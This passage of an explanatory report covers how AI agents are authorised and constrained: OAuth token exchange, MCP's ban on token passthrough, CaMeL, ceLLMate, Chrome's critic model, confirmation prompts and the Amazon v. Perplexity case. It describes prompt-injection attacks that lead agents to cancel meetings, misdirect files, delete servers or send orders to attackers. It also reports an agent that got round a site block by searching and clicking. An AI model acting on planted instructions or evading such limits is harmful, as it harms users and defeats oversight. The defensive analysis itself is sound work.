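scope         = events:write
```

The request has no field for an expiry time. The authorisation server chooses one and reports it in seconds, so a ten-minute token comes back with "expires_in: 600". If the server uses the common JSON format for tokens, the new one might contain:

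```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent" },
  "aud": "calendar-api",
  "scope": "events:write",
  "nbf": 1796040000,
  "exp": 1796040600
}
```

Here "iss" is the server that issued the token, "sub" is the user, "act" is the agent acting for them, and "aud" is the audience. The last two lines give the token's start and end times in seconds, which are 600 apart.

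The standard calls this delegation, because the token identifies both parties. If the connector leaves out the actor token, the result is impersonation, and the calendar receives a token that identifies only the user. Even when the connector supplies an actor token, the authorisation server may issue a token that doesn't name the agent.

A token for several services can grant more than it seems to. If S is the set of scopes and V the set of services in the request, the token asks for every combination,

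S × V.

A task that reads mail and writes to the calendar needs two permissions. A single token with "read" and "write" scopes for both services would grant four, including permission to write mail. Two separate tokens, one only for reading mail and one only for writing to the calendar, would grant just the two that the task needs.

Exchanging a token does not cancel the original, so the broad token has to stay with the connector, out of the agent's reach. The authorisation server should also require any program requesting an exchange to prove its identity. Otherwise, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

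The token's ten-minute lifetime mostly protects against someone who finds a copy later, for example in a log. A misled agent could still cancel every meeting on Friday within seconds, because "events:write" permits it.

### Why MCP forbids passing a token on

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that gets its data from another company's API may not forward the client's token to that API. MCP's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough and gives several reasons for the ban.

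If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others. A client with such a token could also contact the API directly and skip any limits or monitoring on the MCP server. The API might treat a token as already checked by the MCP server when the server had only relayed it. When the server forwards a token, the API's logs may also show the request as coming from someone other than the server.

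Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that binding a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it.

A server with its own credential can still become a confused deputy. Suppose a calendar company identifies an MCP server by one fixed ID, and leaves a cookie in the user's browser once the user approves that ID. An attacker registers their own client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the calendar company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The MCP server then sends an authorisation code to the attacker, who can exchange it for access to the user's calendar. To prevent this, MCP requires the server to ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the calendar company.

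According to *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), the July revision turns lessons from failures like these into firm requirements. These requirements help only where servers use OAuth, and Skverer (2025) could confirm OAuth use in only a small minority of the servers surveyed.

### When a scope is still too broad

The scope "events:write" covers every event on the calendar, while the task is only to move one meeting to one new time. A service is unlikely to define a scope that narrow. GitHub's narrowest permission for labelling an issue, for example, also allows deleting labels.

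South and colleagues separate resource scoping, which limits the data and tools an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits what it does with them. Formal rules work well for resources because software can check each request against a list of folders or web addresses. The rules become long when there are many resources, and they work poorly for open-ended tasks. A user can describe a task more easily in plain language, but a model may interpret a phrase like "private emails" differently in different contexts.

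Researchers have proposed having a model translate the user's words into access rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. In their example, the user allows access to the folders for "projectAlpha" but not to the financial ones. The model lists the project's folders and explicitly blocks one called "financials2023". The proposal depends on the translation being right, which the researchers leave to future work to test.

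They also propose a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent, and it can carry a summary of the goal, an expiry time, and addresses for revocation and for logs. The summary could help a website direct the agent to the right page, but a website cannot enforce a written summary the way it enforces a scope.

Narrowing access is harder when one agent hands work to another. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that there is only one handover, from one client to one service. Each further handover should reduce the permissions, but no widely deployed token format carries a chain of handovers that a service can verify. *AIP* (2026) adds that only the authorisation server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent can't give another agent a weaker copy without asking that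 server. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder add restrictions.

*AIP* also overstates its case when it claims that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. Jones and colleagues allow a token to list earlier agents inside the "act" field, although a service must ignore them when it decides on access. The standard does lack common rules for preserving and checking the list across several exchanges, according to Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Their draft proposes six ways to do it. McGuinness's draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), would make different kinds of token name the agent in the same way. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require every handover to reduce the scope and recommends a time limit on each.

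| Mechanism | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes and expiry | Limits on actions and time | In wide use, but only as fine as each service makes them |
| Audience binding in MCP | A token meant for one server | Required where an MCP server uses OAuth |
| Token exchange | A new token that can be narrower and name the agent | Published standard; each authorisation server decides whether to offer it |
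| Macaroons | Restrictions that any holder can add | Published, with limited deployment |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | The user's signature, the goal, and addresses for revocation and logs | Research proposal |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | Compulsory narrowing at each handover | Proposal |
| The two drafts on naming agents | Consistent names and verifiable chains | Individual drafts, not adopted standards |

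Users today can choose scopes where a service offers them, and may benefit from credentials that expire quickly. Limiting an agent to one task mostly requires software that checks its actions.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

The CaMeL design (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, one model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts values from it. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.

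Suppose the user asks the agent to move Thursday's meeting to the time in Priya's last email and send the agenda to the address she gives. The plan might look like this:

```
email   = get_last_email("Priya")
time    = extract(email, "the proposed time")
address = extract(email, "where to send the agenda")
move_event("Thursday project meeting", time)
send_file("agenda", address)
```

The email also contains a forwarded message in which an attacker says that all of Friday's meetings must be cancelled. The quarantined model may treat this as true, but it cannot add a step to the plan or call a tool, so no meetings are cancelled.

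The attacker can still try to change a value. The planted text might persuade the quarantined model that the agenda should go to the attacker's address. To catch this, the interpreter attaches a label to each value that records where it came from and who may read it. If the agenda's permitted readers are the user and the four invitees, a policy for send_file can require that

address ∈ readers(agenda).

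The attacker is not an invitee, so the interpreter refuses to send the file. The label on the new time could trigger a different rule, such as one that asks the user to confirm any time taken from an email. Without such a rule, the attacker could still move the meeting to three in the morning.

This protection makes some tasks harder because the plan has to exist before the agent reads anything. CaMeL has trouble with a request such as "do everything on the checklist Priya sent", where the untrusted text determines the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of the approach.

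*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether agents can finish everyday tasks despite planted text meant to divert them. The researchers built their own agent with a subset of CaMeL's policies. It could do realistic work, but they had to relax the defences for certain kinds of task. They also report holes in CaMeL's protection. They were proposing a rival system, and banking is only one of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, so the result doesn't show how many tasks CaMeL itself would fail to complete elsewhere.

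Someone also has to write the policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compared several defences on two benchmarks but ran CaMeL on only one, because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies did not carry over faithfully to the other. A company with its own calendar, mail and payment tools would have to do similar work. The paper also describes Progent, a lighter design that derives a policy from the user's request and applies it to later tool calls. A rule that allows send_file would not by itself block a call whose address came from an attacker.

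### ceLLMate: checking what the browser sends

CaMeL's policies rely on tools with clear meanings, such as "send file". A browser agent clicks at a position on the screen, and the same click could open an email or delete it. Blocking particular pages doesn't solve this either. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was stopped from going directly to Hacker News, so it searched for the site and clicked the result.

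Their browser extension, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to the website. A click that places an Amazon order eventually produces a request to a particular address, whatever the button looked like. The process goes as follows:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which links each kind of request to a named action such as "PlaceOrder".
2. The website or another trusted party writes policies for these actions, for example one that allows an order below a chosen amount.
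3. A model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and picks the smallest set of policies that would allow the task.
4. The user reviews the choice and confirms it.
5. The extension checks every request against those policies until the user changes them.

An agent allowed to spend up to $50 per order could still place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one.

The researchers tested the third step on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the wrong policies for two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for five and GPT-5.1 for eight. For the 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a price limit, the models got everything right in 26 to 31 cases. Some errors gave the agent too much access and others too little. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. These tasks were easier than many real requests because the researchers had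 rewritten them to name the website and include realistic limits. ceLLMate rejects a request like "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't name a website.

The security test of the ceLLMate extension covered the case where an attacker had already taken over the agent. Twelve scripts attempted harmful actions on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key, while the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. The extension blocked all 12. This is good evidence that it enforces its rules, but every attack needed an action that the rules prohibited. An attacker could still have the agent post private data in a comment, because comments were allowed and ceLLMate does not track where data came from.

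The extension adds little delay. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without it and between 14.9 and 16 seconds with it, depending on the size of the sitemap. The researchers did not measure how often an agent finished its work under these restrictions, but a policy that is too narrow would presumably stop a task.

Setup is the larger obstacle. The researchers wrote a sitemap by hand for 51 GitLab functions, while GitLab documents roughly 190. If a sitemap leaves out an action, the user is no better protected than before. Meng and colleagues expect website operators to publish sitemaps to protect their users, but operators who don't want agents on their sites have little reason to publish one. The extension also can't interpret WebSocket messages.

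### Chrome's three layers

Chrome's design needs less help from websites. Parker explains that it combines limits on origins, a second model that vets actions, and user confirmations.

For each task, Chrome is supposed to keep one list of origins that Gemini may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. A gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant to the task. If Gemini were comparing train times with the user's calendar, it might get read access to the railway's site and write access to the calendar. A planted instruction to open the user's bank should then fail because the bank is on neither list. Chrome also restricts the web addresses Gemini generates to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address.

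The User Alignment Critic, partly inspired by CaMeL, is a separate Gemini model that checks each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so text from a malicious page can't reach it directly. If the user wants to buy a T-shirt and the planner proposes changing an email address, the critic should reject the change. It would have more trouble catching a wrong value in an action of the right kind, because it has limited information and no written rule like the one CaMeL applies to the agenda.

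The first version was simpler than the design and, according to Parker, tracked only the read-writable origins. This probably explains why Gemini could read a frame from another origin when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few weeks later. They also found it unclear how Chrome decides whether an origin is relevant, or how well that decision resists malicious input.

Berschadski (2026) gives a more recent account from Google's Chrome Enterprise team in *Future Mode Part 2*. In August 2026, the critic was part of auto browse, and Google described the agent as limited to origins relevant to its task. Berschadski doesn't mention the separate read-only list, so it's unclear whether Google added it. He gives no figures for how often the critic stops attacks or blocks legitimate actions. Zenity's researchers got Gemini to delete servers in an Amazon account, but it isn't clear which of these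 layers were active at the time. Google has since patched that attack.

### When should the agent ask?

A service cannot know A, the set of actions the user would approve. The simplest way to find out is to ask.

Chrome's agent needs the user's permission before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, which it identifies from a fixed list. Approval is less certain for purchases, messages and other consequential actions, because Chrome relies partly on models to recognise them and a model can miss one. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, although Berschadski writes that Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action.

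Asking about everything would avoid missed actions but lead to the unread approvals that Zenity Labs warned about, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. Let q be the chance that the software asks about a harmful action, and r the chance that the user reads the prompt and refuses. The chance of stopping the action is then

q × r.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and one of them is harmful. If it asks the user about all 200, the harmful one is always included, but a tired user might read only one prompt in ten, which gives a 10 per cent chance of stopping the harm. If the software asks only about the ten actions it rates riskiest, includes the harmful one 80 per cent of the time, and the user reads nine prompts in ten, the chance rises to 72 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend on how quickly people stop reading, which neither South and colleagues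 nor Zenity Labs measured for agents.

*PACE* (2026) describes a system called RTBAS that asks the user only when automatic screening cannot establish that an action is safe. ceLLMate asks the user about the whole policy once, before the task starts. This produces fewer prompts, but Meng and colleagues did not test whether users would notice a mistake in the policy.

Confirmation prompts are most useful for actions that are hard to undo or that give someone lasting access. These include paying money, sending a message to a new recipient, sharing a folder, creating a key, changing a password and permanently deleting data. Moving a meeting is easy to reverse, so it probably doesn't need a prompt. A service can sometimes offer a way to undo an action instead, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion.

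The approval prompt should show the actual recipient, amount or file, taken from the request rather than the agent's description of it. A prompt reading "share all files with this unknown address" would have been much harder to approve by accident than the plan in Zenity's attack on Claude, which merely included Google Drive.

On top of limits that work even when nobody is paying attention, it is worth having the agent ask for the user's approval before a payment or a permanent deletion, because the user may be the only one who knows that the action is wrong. Approval should be kept to those few actions because people use agents so that they don't have to watch each step. A prompt also stops a background task until someone answers, and it lets a company blame the user for approving something they did not understand.

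### Revocation and logs

If something goes wrong, the user needs to cut off the agent's access and find out what it did. Token exchange can delay the cutoff. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange does not tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling the old one need not cancel the new one. If the user disconnects the calendar three minutes after the exchange, the agent's ten-minute token may work for another seven minutes. An authorisation server can cancel the new token too, but the standard doesn't require it.

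Revoking the token also leaves in place anything the agent has set up, such as a shared folder, a forwarding rule or a new API key. The user has to find and remove each one, which is much easier with a log that separates the agent's actions from the user's.

A delegation token lets the service record both the user and the agent with each request. With impersonation or a browser session, the service can identify only the user. An agent with its own account is even easier to identify, and the user can suspend that account without signing out of their own sessions.

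Chrome shows the agent's steps in a work log. According to Berschadski, it also labels pages the agent visited in the background as agent actions in the browsing history. The log and labels help the user reconstruct what happened, but the labels are in the browser, and the website's own records may still attribute every click to the user.

Even a log that names the agent doesn't show why it acted. If planted text in an invitation led the agent to cancel Friday's meetings, the calendar would record the agent's name and the cancellations, but not the invitation that prompted them. An investigator would also need the agent's own history of what it read, or labels like CaMeL's that record where each value came from. That history can contain private messages and leaked keys, so whoever keeps it must protect it as carefully as the credentials.

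## Is the user's permission enough, or must the service agree too?

A service that issues an API key has agreed to give a program access on terms the service sets. But it issues a login to a person, so when an agent uses that person's session, the service may never have agreed to deal with software. The user has authorized the agent to use their account, but the service owns the computers behind it. Amazon and Perplexity have been litigating this question in US courts since November 2025.

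### What Amazon accused Perplexity of

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before the Comet browser existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity was ordering goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's agent working in customers' own accounts. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to Kaba, Perplexity had released a version that bypassed the block.

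Browsers send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. Comet's string named Google Chrome, and Amazon said that as a result it could not tell the agent from a human customer. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public part of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Even an agent that identified itself would have broken those terms by placing an order from a customer's account.

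Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder that used code instead of a lockpick, according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity answered that Amazon was denying its customers the "right to hire labor", CX Dive reports. It also said Amazon disliked agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

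### The precedent: Facebook v. Power Ventures

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a similar conflict in 2016. Power Ventures, a small social network, used the accounts of consenting Facebook users to promote its own site. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, but Power continued.

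According to the court staff's summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), Power had implied permission from Facebook until it received the letter, and broke the CFAA only by continuing after that. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), Judge Graber compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown that person out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle them to come back. Graber also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

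Amazon's letter quotes this case's warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a platform has withdrawn permission. The parallel is close because Amazon had also sent a letter and put up a block. But no court had applied the precedent to AI agents before the Perplexity case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

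On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order a court can make before trial if the claimant is likely to win. She accepted that users had given Comet permission but found that this did not necessarily mean Amazon had authorised it, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. The order barred Perplexity from customers' password-protected accounts and required it to destroy the Amazon data it had collected through Comet. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

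Much of the appeal concerned who was "accessing" Amazon. Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user was not the only one accessing the store, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, but said that much depended on choosing the right analogy, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

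On 4 August, the court overturned the injunction. The judges treated the agent as a tool and the user as the person who accessed the site (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly (Mondaq, *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*). They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary shoppers criminals.

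The court decided that Perplexity was probably not the party that needed authorisation under the CFAA. It did not decide that a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal, so *Power Ventures* still stands. The ruling leaves open what happens when the agent's browser runs on the provider's computers, as OpenAI's cloud browser does.

| | Power Ventures | Comet on the user's computer | A browser in the provider's cloud |
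|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user agree? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whose computer contacts the website? | Power's | The user's | The provider's |
| Who accesses it under the CFAA? | Power | Probably the user | Unsettled |

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a technologist who used to work at Mozilla, argues that the computer's location is a poor guide to who is in control. Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's machine, and the agent would work without Perplexity's servers. A company could also send its own traffic through a customer's browser without the customer directing any of it. These are good objections to building a general rule on the August decision, which the judges limited to the CFAA and the evidence before them.

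### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relied more on contract law than on hacking law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

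Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. By 1 December, the judge had cut some claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The assistant may work differently on iPhones and iPads, which would matter because the August ruling depended on how Comet connects to Amazon.

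The turn to contract law could be bad for customers. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its users, so if anyone is breaking them, the customers are. The appeals court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. There is no sign that it has, but it could presumably close their accounts.

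### Competition or security?

Amazon has commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. Sellers pay for prominent places in its search results, and an agent can ignore those placements. The founder of Skyfire points out in PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Agents Crash Amazon’s Gate and Spark a Legal Showdown* that Amazon also no longer sees what shoppers look at and reject before they buy. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. The appeals court said the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

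*Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* adds that a website that can use its terms to dictate which software visitors run could also ban ad blockers and sue the companies that make them. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also claims that customers get worse service through Comet, which may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery, but customers who choose Comet can judge that for themselves.

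The security argument for requiring the service's agreement is stronger than it looked in court. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence that Comet would create cyber risks for the company "weak", according to Bristows' *Agentic AI*. The following day, Zenity presented its attacks on Comet and Atlas, one of which resulted in an Amazon order being sent to the attacker's address. A shop that can't recognise an agent can't apply extra checks to its purchases. This is a good reason to require agents to identify themselves, but a weaker reason to exclude all agents that do.

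Amazon made similar complaints when it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, from its store on 20 September. According to Constantin, Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse puts credentials in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, but hiding a password from the model does not answer a shop's objection to another company storing it.

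### When the passwords opened bank accounts

Banks had the same argument years earlier. Budgeting apps and payment firms asked customers for their online banking passwords, signed in as the customers and copied the figures from the page. This is called screen scraping. The apps were useful and the customers had agreed, but the practice had the same faults as giving out a Gmail password to import contacts. Banks also could not easily tell the firms from customers or thieves.

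The European Union settled much of this by law. Its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gives licensed firms a right to access a customer's payment account with the customer's consent, even without a contract with the bank. A bank therefore can't refuse a firm merely because it is a competitor. Detailed rules that took effect in September 2019 require the firms to identify themselves to the bank rather than pretend to be the customer. The bank can build a dedicated interface for them or adapt its ordinary online banking.

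Customers no longer had to give an app their password if their bank offered a good interface. But banks had to pay to build the interfaces, and firms complained that some were unreliable or left out information that customers could see on the bank's website. Customers also had to renew an app's access regularly, at first every 90 days. The directive covers only payment accounts, so a firm that wanted to show someone's mortgage or pension needed another way to get the data.

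The United States relied mostly on private agreements, under which many large banks moved data firms from passwords to APIs that use OAuth. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule requiring banks to share data at a customer's request without charge. Banks challenged the rule in court, and in 2025 the bureau began to reconsider it. That summer, JPMorgan was in a dispute with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, over what Plaid should pay for access. PYMNTS reports that this dispute has been compared to Amazon's. The comparison shows that a dedicated interface does not settle disputes over access, because whoever runs the interface can charge for it unless a law prohibits charging.

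### How a website can recognise an agent

A user-agent string is easy to fake. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses a cryptographic signature instead. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its website and keeps the matching private key. The agent's software signs parts of each request, typically including the name of the site it is contacting and an expiry time, and that site checks the signature against the published key. Someone who copies such a signature cannot use it at another site or after it expires.

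The signature shows which company runs the agent, but not that the user asked for the purchase or that nobody has misled the model. Signing works better for browsers in a provider's cloud than for those on users' computers. If every copy of a browser contained the same private key, someone would soon extract it, so the company would have to give each copy its own key or sign the requests on its servers.

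Operators may also not want their agents to be recognised, because a signature makes an agent easier to block, and Amazon's terms would keep an identified agent out of customers' accounts. Smaller browsers have disguised themselves for years, more innocently, because websites often switch off features for browsers they don't know. Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's user-agent string, and Brave often does something similar, according to *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*.

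European payment firms agree to identify themselves because they get a right of access in return. Web Bot Auth gives agents no such right, and online shops have no general duty to admit them. An operator that voluntarily identifies its agent therefore relies on the shop's goodwill, or on a business agreement that a small company may not be able to get.

### Who pays for the agent's mistake?

Suppose an agent buys twelve phones instead of one, or follows a planted instruction and sends one to a thief. In either case, the shop receives a valid session cookie and a complete order. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the shop or the bank that issued the card.

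US law gives only a partial answer. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal, so the order for twelve phones may well be binding unless the shop accepts returns. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a charge is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The user authorised the agent to buy a phone. In the case of the planted instruction, the user could argue that the thief made the purchase through the agent, and the bank could reply that the user had given the agent control of the account.

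The August ruling treats the agent as the user's tool under the CFAA, which might suggest that the user is responsible. But the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as negligence claims. A provider's terms may also limit what a customer can recover. Kaba says that Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for data security.

A customer who disputes a purchase also has to show what happened, and the provider may hold the only evidence of a planted instruction.
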